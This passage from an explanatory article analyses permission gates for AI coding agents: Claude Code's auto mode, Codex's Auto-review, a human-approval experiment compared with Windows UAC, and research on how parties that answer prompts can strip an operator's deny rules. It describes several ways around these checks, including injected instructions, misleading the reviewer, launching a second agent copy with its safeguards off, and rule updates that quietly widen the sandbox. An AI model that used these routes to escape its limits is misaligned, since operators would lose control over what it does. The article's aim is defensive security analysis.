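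In one task, a user asks the agent to update a rent payment after reading a letter from the landlord. The necessary call changes that payment to the new amount, but an unnecessary call could use the same tool to redirect a different payment to an attacker. A gate that allowed the second call would leave the agent with a privilege it didn't need, even if the agent never tried to use it.

The score, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unnecessary calls that a gate allows, weighted by harm:

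leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over unnecessary calls allowed / Σ *w*(*c*) over all unnecessary calls

The weight *w* is 1 for a harmless read and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Auto mode scored 0.30, while four research defences scored between 0.08 and 0.11 with the same model making the decisions. A list of the tools each task needed, with no limits on how the agent used them, scored 0.36.

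Auto mode interfered less with legitimate work than three of the four research defences. The agent completed 92.4% of ordinary tasks without auto mode and 89.0% with it, a loss of 3.4 percentage points. Those three defences reduced the completion rate by 11 to 35 points, and the fourth did not reduce it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which aims to block dangerous actions rather than every unnecessary one. The harm weighting reduces but doesn't remove this problem. Sharma and colleagues could also score auto mode only on calls they got its agent to make, with no earlier actions in the record. Their own rules supplied 73% of the labels. Still, auto mode would have permitted the calls needed for 74 of the 581 attacks they checked. In those cases, the user would have depended on the agent refusing to make the calls.

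The researchers put an instruction in the agent's system prompt to get it to make a particular call. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This is consistent with the classifier's design, which checks the user's messages for authorisation. Any program that can write a message in the user's name may therefore be able to approve actions, which text on a web page cannot do directly.

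### Codex's Auto-review

When Auto-review is on in Codex, a separate Codex agent instead of the operator judges requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as to use the network or write to another folder.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In the earlier notation, the gate *f* still returns "prompt" for the same actions, and only the party that answers changes. In Claude Code, entering auto mode replaces *m*, so *f* changes. Codex's unreviewed commands remain inside the sandbox, while Claude Code's auto mode works with or without one. If Codex's reviewer wrongly approves a request to leave the sandbox, that action runs outside it. A command that Claude Code's classifier wrongly approves can still run inside a sandbox if the operator has turned one on.

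*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way forward after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

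OpenAI measured missed actions on separate test sets, most of them synthetic. Auto-review failed to deny 9.7% of overeager actions and 0.7% of injected attempts to run hostile code or send data out. The miss rate for injected actions rose to 9.8% when OpenAI also counted deletions and data tampering, although its researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. OpenAI's 9.7% and Anthropic's 17% cannot be used to rank the two systems, because the first comes from synthetic cases and the second from real sessions.

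The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer receives. OpenAI's reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks. The reviewer can therefore find out who owns a job, but an attacker's text or the agent's explanation may influence it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review is not a defence against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, since such an agent could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

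Yang and colleagues still found errors when the reviewing model had extra information. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. With the scope stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible. It approved these actions despite the lack of consent because the damage would be limited.

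Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Broad allow rules cause the same trouble in Codex as in Claude Code. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command that began with the word "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to launch a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. The first agent could stay under review in its own mode and hand any forbidden action to the second.

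## Human approval as the gate

In Manual mode, an agent's safety depends on how its operator answers permission prompts. An operator who reads each prompt can stop a dangerous command before it runs, but one who approves everything gives the agent almost the same freedom as bypassPermissions, though the agent works more slowly. Microsoft has relied on a similar prompt in Windows for almost twenty years.

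### User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, lets administrators work without administrator rights most of the time. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows creates two access tokens when an administrator signs in, one with full administrator rights and one without. A token records what a program may do on the user's behalf. The desktop runs with the weaker token, and programs the user starts from it inherit that token. When a program needs the stronger token, Windows displays an elevation prompt. An administrator answers Yes or No, while a standard user has to enter an administrator's credentials.

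By default, the prompt appears on the secure desktop, a separate screen that Windows switches to after dimming the ordinary one. The user has to answer before continuing. Only Windows processes can access the secure desktop, so other programs cannot click Yes. Malware can imitate the secure desktop, but clicking Yes on the imitation does not give the malware administrator rights.

Claude Code has no equivalent of a secure desktop in the terminal, where a keystroke from the agent can look the same as one from the operator. A secure desktop would establish that a person had answered, but not that they had understood the question.

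Users often find it hard to decide whether to approve a UAC prompt. It identifies the program and uses colour to distinguish verified publishers from unknown ones, but it doesn't show what the program will do with its new rights. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, notes that the program named in the prompt may not correspond to the operation that follows. An agent's approval prompt at least shows the command.

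Users can also choose how often Windows asks for approval. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* lists four levels. At the lowest, "Never notify", Windows automatically approves every elevation request from an administrator and denies every one from a standard user, so the setting works like bypassPermissions for administrators and like dontAsk for standard users.

### Whether the prompt is a security boundary

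Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, not a security boundary, in its criteria for fixing Windows flaws, last revised in May 2026. Microsoft defines a security boundary as a separation between code and data with different levels of trust, and a defence-in-depth feature as one that makes an attack harder but may have limits built into its design. The company intends to issue a security update if someone finds a serious way around a boundary. It does not do so by default for ways around UAC, though it may fix them in a later version of Windows.

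Microsoft took this position as early as the Vista era, when Mark Russinovich, one of its senior engineers, wrote that possible attacks on the elevation mechanism "are not security bugs", however easy they were, because elevation did not define a boundary. Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* quotes the explanation that Microsoft had accepted some openings for the sake of convenience and compatibility with existing programs.

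Google Project Zero traces the weakness to using one account for both levels of privilege. An administrator's ordinary and elevated programs share files and settings, so an ordinary program may be able to tamper with something an elevated one uses. Microsoft added to the problem in Windows 7, which reduced the number of prompts by elevating selected Microsoft programs without prompting the user. Attackers could misuse some of these programs to gain administrator rights silently. By January 2026, a public collection listed 81 ways around UAC, some of which Microsoft had fixed.

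Coding agents have both problems. The agent usually shares the operator's account, and its developers reduce prompts by exempting actions that seem routine.

Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov studied and interviewed 45 Windows users for *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). All of them used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of low-privilege accounts or the risks of high-privilege ones. The researchers concluded that 69% did not apply the UAC approach correctly. The sample was small and the versions of Windows are old, but most of these users did not know what the prompt was protecting, so a click on Yes may not express informed consent.

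According to a post from Microsoft's support staff, several customers required administrators to enter a password at every prompt so that they would not click through automatically. However, a fake prompt could then collect the password. Microsoft's design guide *User Account Control* advises developers to eliminate unnecessary elevation, which would leave users with fewer prompts to judge.

### Microsoft's replacement

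Administrator protection, Microsoft's newer alternative to UAC's usual prompt for administrators, uses separate accounts for standard and administrator privileges. When the user approves a task, Windows creates an administrator token from a hidden account with its own files and settings. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, Windows gives that token to the program that requested it and destroys the token when the program ends. The user confirms each request through Windows Hello, which can check a face, fingerprint or PIN, and Windows no longer exempts its own programs from the prompt.

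Microsoft first described the feature as a new security boundary and promised to fix reported flaws in it. Google Project Zero found nine ways around it in test versions, and Microsoft fixed them all. The company released the feature in October 2025, disabled it by December because of a compatibility problem, and began releasing it again in August 2026.

By then Microsoft had changed its description. In the August release notes, it states that the feature "isn't classified as a formal security boundary", but gives no reason. Brink's *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* reproduces the notes beside the older text. Administrator protection is off by default, including in the latest annual release, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

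Although the design does not count as a boundary, it usefully limits each approval to one program, and the approval expires when that program ends. Most permission modes lack these limits, so a looser mode stays in force until someone changes it.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a direct test of human approval in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

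The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands may have been harder for both the testers and auto mode to recognise. A person who reviews whatever a classifier has approved may therefore add less protection than one would expect from a second check.

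Testers also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing many harmless ones. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose the point of the swap at random. Testers who approved quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, so the later group may have included more careless reviewers from the start.

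Even diligent people can develop approval fatigue. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, the operator would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command they found. Few people would keep that up while trying to finish other work.

### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It published the study in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, where it also reported that business customers using auto mode shipped about 25% more code changes. The raw counts make the main result easy to check, and an outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic does not state how many different commands the study used or who chose them. If there were only a few, the study would be weak evidence of how either check handles other dangers, despite its large number of testers.

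The testers also had little to lose, so a developer who would hesitate before deleting their own work might have approved the same deletion in a test environment. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, but probably not as careful as they would be if they risked losing a week's code. Auto mode would still come out ahead even if this bias were fairly large, because people would have to catch dangerous commands about six and a half times as often in their own projects to match its 89%.

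A more serious limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. A classifier can detect a blatant attempt to destroy data without inferring exactly what the user wanted. It does much worse when the request leaves the scope open, as in the tests of vague requests described earlier. An operator may know that a colleague owns some of the files in a folder, but the classifier has no way to get that information.

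But the operator has to read the prompt to use that knowledge, and sometimes reading isn't enough. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The command resembled the request, so a reviewer would have needed to know what the role permitted to spot the mistake. Auto mode blocked the command, but this is one example chosen by the vendor, so it doesn't show how often auto mode catches such mistakes.

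The experiment also measured only how often harmful commands were refused, so a check that refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic gives no figures from this study for how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands.

In addition to the experiment, Anthropic analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

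These users had real work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if Anthropic's systems flagged a larger share of auto sessions, the difference across all sessions could be smaller than it appears.

Neither source compares auto mode with careful human review of every action. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review that way, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

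The evidence supports the claim that auto mode catches blatant dangers more often than typical users do. It also undermines the assumption behind Manual mode, because a user's approval of a prompt is poor evidence that anyone reviewed the action. It is still unclear whether an attentive person or a classifier is better at catching subtle dangers.

### What people approve in ordinary use

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. On its own, though, the figure cannot distinguish careful users from careless ones. If *π* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous prompts that people refuse, and *b* the share of harmless prompts they refuse, then

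approval rate = 1 − [*πh* + (1 − *π*)*b*]

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, raising *h*, the share of dangerous prompts that reviewers refuse, from 13.6% to 100% would lower the approval rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A 97% approval rate could therefore come from perfect reviewers or very poor ones. The experiment is better evidence of reflexive approval than the approval rate is, because it used commands that the testers should have refused.

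Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come at a natural pause and describe the work in ordinary language, while permission requests interrupt the work with a question about a technical detail. People may pay more attention to questions that they understand and see less often.

There are other explanations for the gap. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one, and it need not mean that the plan was dangerous. People who use plan mode may also be more inclined to supervise. A plan contains many choices, too, any of which could prompt a rejection. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each of *n* steps, the chance of rejecting the whole plan would be

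1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 39% at about 16 steps, with no difference in attention. The gap gives designers a reason to try asking fewer, larger questions, but it does not show that people would catch more dangerous actions that way. A plan can also look sensible while a command that carries it out is harmful.

Any estimate of whether auto mode makes people safer depends on which mode they would otherwise use. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions, so their operators have given up prompts before the agent does anything. Auto mode would add a check to those sessions, which have almost none, but it would only replace one check with another for an operator who reads every prompt in Manual.

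### When the prompt protects the mode itself

Some policy changes also depend on an operator's answer. For instance, when the agent tries to edit its own settings file in Manual mode, its power depends on how often the operator approves the edits.

If the operator refuses only 5% of dangerous prompts late in a long session, an edit that loosens the agent's limits has a 95% chance of being approved. Anthropic did not test prompts for such edits, and a warning about a settings file may stand out more than an ordinary command. But a scaffold's designer should not count on that, because one mistaken approval can weaken the checks on everything that follows.

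Requiring the operator to initiate a mode change is safer than letting the agent ask for it. Claude Code does this for bypassPermissions, which an operator cannot enter by approving a prompt unless someone made the mode available beforehand. A fixed refusal, such as Dispach's write-time floor, goes further because there is no prompt to approve.

### "Don't ask again"

Prompts also lead people to change the policy themselves. An operator who chooses "yes, and don't ask again" approves the current command and also allows similar commands to run later without a prompt, usually without seeing any examples of those later commands.

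The saved rule can loosen the approval requirement much as a mode change does, and it outlasts the session. A user may create it in a second or two, often to get back to work, and it can stay in force for months.

The broader the rule, the more the agent can do without approval. A rule for one project's test command removes a prompt that the operator would otherwise see many times a day. A rule for every command that begins with "python" allows almost anything, because the Python interpreter runs whatever code it receives. The agent can write code that deletes files or sends them over the network, then run it under that rule.

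Such rules are common. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which it considers practically equivalent, but it does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly half had a broad rule; otherwise, about a quarter did. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point used bypassPermissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

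Narrow saved rules may improve safety by reducing fatigue. An operator who no longer sees a prompt for every test run may pay more attention to an unfamiliar command, and the skipped prompts probably caught few problems.

That argument is weaker for broad rules, because even a tired operator gets repeated chances to notice a problem when approving commands one at a time. If the operator had an independent 5% chance of refusing each of 20 dangerous commands, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 64%, and that refusal could reveal that something was wrong. With a broad rule that covers all 20 commands, the operator would see none of those prompts.

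The scaffold often derives the proposed approval rule from the agent's command, so the operator does not always decide alone how broad the rule is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse* that untrusted content can influence how broad a rule the agent requests.

A scaffold could make the operator's decision easier if it offered one-time approval by default and let saved rules expire. When it offers a lasting rule, it could show examples of other commands the rule would allow. An operator has better grounds to refuse a rule for running a test script after seeing that it would also allow deleting the project.

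## The right to approve an action and the right to change the rules

An operator who clicks "don't ask again" uses both the power to decide a single call and the power to administer the policy, which means changing the rules for later calls. Nobody needs to distinguish these powers while the operator holds both, but the difference matters as soon as someone else answers the prompts.

Older access-control systems separate the right to approve an action from the right to change the rules. In role-based access control, permission to use a role does not include permission to assign it. Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of machines, lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold, and SELinux treats loading new rules as a separate permission. Fei and colleagues found that in several coding agents, a party given the right to approve actions also gets the right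 to change the rules.

### Why other parties answer prompts

Few people can sit beside an agent for hours approving commands, so some operators hand the job to an answering party, which answers permission prompts in their place. This may be a security plugin that vets tool calls, an approval service shared by a team, or a mobile app that lets the operator control a session from elsewhere.

Claude Code accepts such answers by four routes. A plugin's hook can answer in place of the dialog, a prompt handler can answer in an unattended session, a program that embeds Claude Code can reply through a function call, and a remote app can reply through a bridge. Anthropic explains that if a hook and an embedding program both receive the prompt, the first decision applies. In sessions that can't show prompts, the hooks still run, and Claude Code denies the call if none of them returns a decision.

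A hook that answers a permission prompt can also change the permission policy. Claude Code may send the hook suggested changes along with the prompt, such as a new allow rule or a different permission mode, and the hook can return changes with its decision. Each change specifies whether it applies to the current session or is saved to a settings file. This lets an operator tap "always allow" on a phone and not be asked the same question again. The changes can also remove rules, including deny rules. However, a switch to bypassPermissions has no effect unless that mode was available from launch, and the hook's answer cannot write to managed settings.

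Fei and colleagues read the code of 70 relays, which pass Claude Code's prompts to a phone, web page or chat. In 37 of them, the remote side could send only a decision. In 25, it could also choose among changes that Claude Code or the relay had proposed. Five forwarded rule changes that the remote side had written itself, and the researchers could not tell from the code what the other three allowed. One of the five is Anthropic's own Remote Control, which lets whoever controls the operator's claude.ai account answer the prompts. The rest of the sample was fairly popular open-source tools, so the proportions may not hold for obscure ones.

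### A guarantee about single calls

Fei and colleagues showed that a party trusted only to answer prompts could use an answer to remove the operator's restrictions. Yet according to Anthropic's documentation, an answer cannot override a matching deny rule. Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules when a hook allows a call, and Anthropic has fixed this check three times.

Each call met the guarantee under the rules in force at the time, but the run as a whole did not, as in System Z. Surapani and colleagues argue that in a well-built system, authority can only shrink as it passes from one party to the next. Here, the answering party gained a power that the operator never meant to give it.

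The loss can also last. Claude Code stores each rule as plain text with no author, so a rule change that came with an answer looks the same as one made by hand. Fei and colleagues found the same 87 fields in the session logs from both cases. Anthropic's dialog lists every rule and the settings file it comes from, but the file does not identify who added the rule. An operator who uninstalls a plugin therefore has no reliable way to find out what it changed.

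### The first bound

Refusing every change would be safe but would disable "always allow" for anyone who answers from a phone. Fei and colleagues therefore worked out exactly which changes a scaffold can accept.

Let *R* now stand for the whole collection of rules in force. A reader is any check that consults those rules and refuses some actions, such as the permission check or a sandbox. The denied set is

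*M*(*R*) = all the actions that at least one reader refuses under *R*

Actions that merely cause a prompt are not in *M*(*R*), because the answering party can approve them. An update *u* turns the rules *R* into *u*(*R*), and a filter decides whether the scaffold applies it. A run starts with the operator's rules *R*₀ and continues through *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. The filter is safe if, whatever updates the answering parties send,

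*M*(*R*ₜ) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀) at every step *t*

The symbol ⊇ means "contains", so everything the operator denied at the start has to stay denied.

If the scaffold keeps no record of who wrote each rule, a safe filter can accept an update only if

*M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*)

This condition is sufficient because if no single update removes an action from the denied set, no sequence of updates can. It is also necessary. Suppose a filter accepts an update that removes one action from the denied set. Without authorship records, the scaffold cannot rule out that the operator wrote all the current rules, so in some run the update removes one of the operator's restrictions. The drawback is that, for the same reason, a plugin cannot withdraw even a restriction it added itself.

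A filter that checks only the update has to reject anything that could shrink the denied set under some policy. If it also checks the current rules, it can accept a little more. For example, if the operator has denied access to a whole folder, the filter can let a party delete a redundant rule about one file inside.

That extra freedom can be slow to check, because the filter must determine whether the remaining rules cover the deleted one. This is fast when the patterns use only one kind of wildcard. With two or more, as in Claude Code's path rules, the problem is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A practical filter would use an approximation that sometimes refuses a harmless deletion.

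### The extension to permission modes

Leaving prompts out of the denied set makes sense during the current session, because whoever answers them could approve the call anyway. But an update to a settings file also affects later sessions, when the operator may be the one answering. If the update has turned a prompt into an automatic approval, the operator no longer gets to decide whether to allow the call.

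Fei and colleagues therefore extend the bound for updates that go into a settings file. Such an update may not make any call's outcome under those files less strict. From least to most strict, the outcomes are allow, prompt and deny. This is the same test described earlier for an agent that changes its own mode. It rules out, for example, a change from Manual to acceptEdits or from dontAsk to Manual.

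Claude Code did not meet this condition. In both releases that Fei and colleagues tested, an answer could save acceptEdits as the mode, and in all six runs the next session then wrote a file without a prompt. Claude Code never saved bypassPermissions, even when an answer requested it.

### Three rules and three changes

Suppose an operator works in Manual mode with three rules. A deny rule covers a password file in the project folder, an ask rule covers pushes, and an allow rule covers the project's tests. Ignoring sandboxes, the table shows what happens to five actions after each of three updates.

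| Action | Before | Allow rule added for installing packages | Deny rule deleted | Mode changed to acceptEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the password file | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Push | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Run the tests | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Install a package | Prompt | Allow | Prompt | Prompt |
| Edit a source file | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Allow |

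Deleting the deny rule takes the password file out of the denied set, so the first bound forbids the deletion. Reading the file would go straight from denied to allowed, because Manual mode lets the agent read files in the working directory without asking. The other two updates each remove a prompt but don't change the denied set, so the first bound permits them. The extension forbids all three updates if they are saved to a settings file.

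The form of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Adding an allow rule for the password file would change nothing here, because Claude Code checks deny rules first. Replacing the list of deny rules, even with a longer one, would open the password file if the new list left that file out.

### When a sandbox reads the same rules

The table applies when the permission check is the only reader. Claude Code's sandbox adds three more readers, one for the files that commands may read, one for the files they may write, and one for the hosts they may contact.

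Suppose an answer adds a rule that lets the agent fetch pages from one website. In the permission check, this rule only removes a prompt. But the sandbox also uses it as an entry in its list of permitted hosts, so shell commands can now contact that website too. The sandbox refused those connections before, so the denied set has shrunk and the first bound forbids the update. The rule for installing packages is still acceptable because the sandbox does not read rules about commands.

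Deleting a deny rule also removes the sandbox's limit on the same file, because both depend on one list. A single change to that list can therefore remove what appear to the operator to be two separate barriers.

Without a sandbox, a party that can approve commands can already do plenty of damage, especially as Claude Code lets an answer rewrite the command it approves. A strict sandbox confines a rewritten command, but a change to the rules can move the sandbox's limits and stay in force after the party has gone. A plugin that runs its own script on the operator's computer can also do damage without the right to change the rules, because the script has the operator's rights and does not need a prompt to misuse them. Fei and colleagues therefore concentrate on remote services that have no access to the operator's files.

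### What authorship records make possible

A scaffold that labels each rule with its author can be more generous. Let *R*_c be the rules labelled with party *c*. A filter can accept an update *u* from party *e* if

*M*(*u*(*R*)_c) ⊇ *M*(*R*_c) for every party *c* other than *e*

Each party can then lift only the restrictions that it alone imposed. This holds if a deny rule stays in force whatever rules other parties add, as it does when a scaffold checks deny rules first.

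The protection the labels give depends on which parties they distinguish. If the scaffold records only whether a rule is the operator's, the operator's restrictions are safe, but one plugin can delete the deny rules that a security plugin added. To protect plugins from each other, the scaffold needs a separate label for each one.

The filter also has to examine each author's rules separately. A party could bypass a simpler check that refuses an update only if it immediately allows an action that another party's rules had denied. The party first adds its own copy of the operator's deny rule. It can then delete the original, since the copy still applies, and then delete the copy, which looks like withdrawing its own restriction. Both deletions pass the check, even though together they remove the operator's restriction.

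Fei and colleagues found an easy way to enforce the second bound. The filter looks up the label on every rule that an update would delete or replace, and accepts the update only if all of those rules belong to the sender. It doesn't compare patterns, so it avoids the hard wildcard problem and ran about a hundred times faster in their tests. It refuses some harmless changes, such as deleting another party's redundant rule. The answering parties must also be unable to change the labels, or a party could relabel the operator's rules as its own.

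Labeling each allow rule with its author doesn't solve the sandbox problem. If the sandbox uses the allow rules as its list of what to permit, a new rule from any party lifts the restriction for everyone. The scaffold has to reject such additions or take the list from a source that answers to approval prompts can't change.

Labelling each rule with its source makes plugins easier to remove. The coding agent Gemini CLI attaches an extension's name to each rule it contributes, and deletes exactly those rules when the extension stops. In Claude Code, a plugin's saved rule may be identical to one the operator wrote, and nothing in the settings file distinguishes them.

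### When a saved answer is safe

Some scaffolds don't let the party that answers approval requests change the rules directly, but they save its "always" answers as allow rules. If deny rules always win, a saved allow rule can't override them. In other scaffolds, the highest-ranked matching rule decides, so an allow rule can override a lower-ranked deny rule.

Suppose the operator has denied pushes, and someone answers "always" when the agent asks to run a harmless Git command. The scaffold may save a rule allowing every command that begins with "git". The agent still can't push if deny rules take precedence, but it can if the last matching rule wins, because the new rule then overrides the denial. This can happen without malice, and the operator may be the one who answered "always".

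Let *s*(*c*) be the set of calls that the scaffold allows after an "always" answer to call *c*. Assuming that a deny rule wins any tie, saving answers is safe for every set of operator rules if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- every saved rule ranks no higher than the operator's lowest-ranked deny rule
- *s*(*c*) = {*c*} for every call *c*, so the scaffold saves only the exact call that it asked about

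The second condition works because a call that the rules already deny never produces a prompt, so saving only the prompted call can't affect a denied one.

A simulation matched the theorem. When each saved answer applied to every command with the same first word, 2,567 of 5,000 random runs lost an operator's restriction under "last match wins", and 2,591 of 5,000 did under numbered priorities. No runs lost a restriction when deny rules always won. Under the first two systems, the losses fell to zero once the scaffold saved only the exact call or ranked saved rules low enough. The simulated rules were random, so these rates do not predict how often real operators lose a restriction.

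The condition also leaves designers of "don't ask again" buttons two options, at least for the permission check. The buttons can save broad rules to reduce approval fatigue if deny rules always override them. Otherwise, each button has to save a rule that matches only one exact call, which will spare the operator far fewer prompts.

### Thirteen designs in ten systems

To test the theory, Fei and colleagues read the source code of fourteen agent scaffolds. In five of them, including OpenHands, only the operator can answer prompts, which avoids the problem. Across the other nine and a research system called Progent, they found thirteen designs in which another party can influence later decisions. They predicted whether the operator's restrictions would survive in each design based on three factors: what the other party may change, how each reader combines the rules (including their ranks),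 and whether the scaffold records who wrote each rule.

All thirteen predictions were correct. The researchers ran nine of the designs on two releases each and checked the other four against source code or a model of the policy. They wrote down five of the predictions before running the relevant system.

The following designs kept the operator's restrictions:

| Design | Why the restrictions survive |
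|---|---|
| Claude Code's managed settings | No answer can change them |
| A session-only mode for answers in Claude Code, which Anthropic has left unused | It drops removals and limits additions to the session |
| Gemini CLI's extensions | They can add deny and ask rules but not allow rules |
| Progent | It automatically applies only changes that a solver has confirmed to be narrower |
| GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code | It checks the deny list before any allow rule |
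| Codex's permission check | The strictest matching rule wins |

The verdict on Codex applies only to its permission check. Its sandbox also reads saved allow rules, and adding one can lift a sandbox restriction. A product can have both safe and unsafe designs, so its place in the table does not mean the rest of the product is safe.

Seven designs were unsafe. Claude Code's default handling of answers let an answer delete or replace deny rules. Two others let the program that drives a session directly change the operator's list of forbidden actions. Another two saved broad "always" answers above the operator's deny rules. In the last two, a plugin could replace the component that makes the decision. A request that had failed before the plugin loaded then succeeded, even after the plugin had stopped.

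One of the designs with ranked rules allowed an exact test of the theorem. It gave every saved answer a priority of 950, while the operator's rules could go up to 999. Since ties go to the deny rule, the theorem implies that a deny rule needs a priority of at least 950 to override a saved answer. The denied command ran in all six runs when the operator's rule was set at 949, and in none when it was set at 950.

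Once someone has correctly read how a scaffold combines its rules, the outcome follows almost by deduction, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. It mainly shows that the model leaves out nothing important about these systems, and the five advance predictions are the best evidence for that. Fei and colleagues looked for designs in which another party can affect the rules, and one product could supply several, so seven failures out of thirteen do not mean that about half of all agents are unsafe.

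### The repair and its cost

Claude Code's four answer routes apply different checks, but they all lead to the same step, which applies and saves the updates. Fei and colleagues added a filter at that step in their own copies of the program, so that the filter would also cover any route Anthropic adds later.

The filter enforces the first bound. It blocks changes that would delete or replace deny rules, or add allow rules that widen the sandbox. It lets other allow rules through, so "always allow" still works for ordinary commands. A less strict version would accept the sandbox-related rules for the current session only, which would not widen the sandbox because the sandbox does not read session rules.

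When the filter rejects an update, Claude Code refuses the whole answer, including the approval. The party may have approved the call expecting the rule to change too, so carrying out the approval alone would mean acting on an answer nobody gave. On two of the routes, the question then went back to the operator's screen.

With whole-answer refusal, the operator's rules and the sandbox stayed in force in all 42 test runs. The researchers also simulated 20,000 random runs with several filters. The existing behaviour lost at least one restriction in more than half of them. A filter that protected only the deny rules did so in more than a third, because it ignored the sandbox. The filters that respected the bounds lost none. Every filter decided within 1.2 milliseconds.

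A filter that checks temporary and permanent rules together can discard a permanent deny rule as redundant because a temporary session rule already covers it. The restriction is then lost when the session ends. In the simulation, this mistake removed an operator's restriction in 238 runs.

The repair would disrupt few existing plugins. Fei and colleagues fetched 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace. Of these, 253 had a hook that could answer a prompt, and only two sent policy updates. Both chose among changes that Claude Code had suggested, and in the tests these were session-only changes to directories or the mode, which the filter accepts. The small number is a poor measure of the danger, since an attacker needs only one answering party that the operator trusts.

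The filter does not enforce the extension to modes, so an answer can still save a looser mode for later sessions. Preventing this would mean making new allow rules and changes of mode or directory last for only one session. An operator who wanted to save an "always allow" rule from a phone would then need a scaffold that records authorship, so it could recognise the rule as the operator's.

### Protection in the meantime

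Until scaffolds adopt such a filter, Fei and colleagues advise operators to keep their deny rules in managed settings or in a settings file named on the command line, because answers to approval prompts can't change either one. In their tests, all six attempts to remove a deny rule from managed settings failed. They also suggest using managed settings to restrict which hosts the sandbox can contact. Ask rules can't replace deny rules, because whoever answers the other prompts also answers the ones that ask rules trigger. If a relay is necessary, it is safer to use one that can send only a decision than one that also forwards rule changes.

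Fei and colleagues report that they received no reply from Anthropic and that the weakness was still present in version 2.1.327, the latest when they wrote. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* and *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) list no fix under the later versions 2.1.331, 2.1.332, 2.1.333 or 2.1.335. Vendors sometimes repair security flaws without announcing it, so the missing entry does not prove that the weakness remains.

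Anthropic has also limited the powers of parties that answer permission requests in other ways. On 9 November, it stopped apps connected through Remote Control from moving a session to another folder, which could have put different project rules into effect. Ten days earlier, it stopped hooks from approving calls to outside tools in some cloud sessions in auto mode. The classifier or a permission prompt now decides whether to allow those calls.

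Another developer's agent ranked saved answers above the operator's deny rules. The development version now saves those answers safely. The developer's security policy describes the permission system as a usability feature, not a security boundary, much as Microsoft describes User Account Control (UAC).
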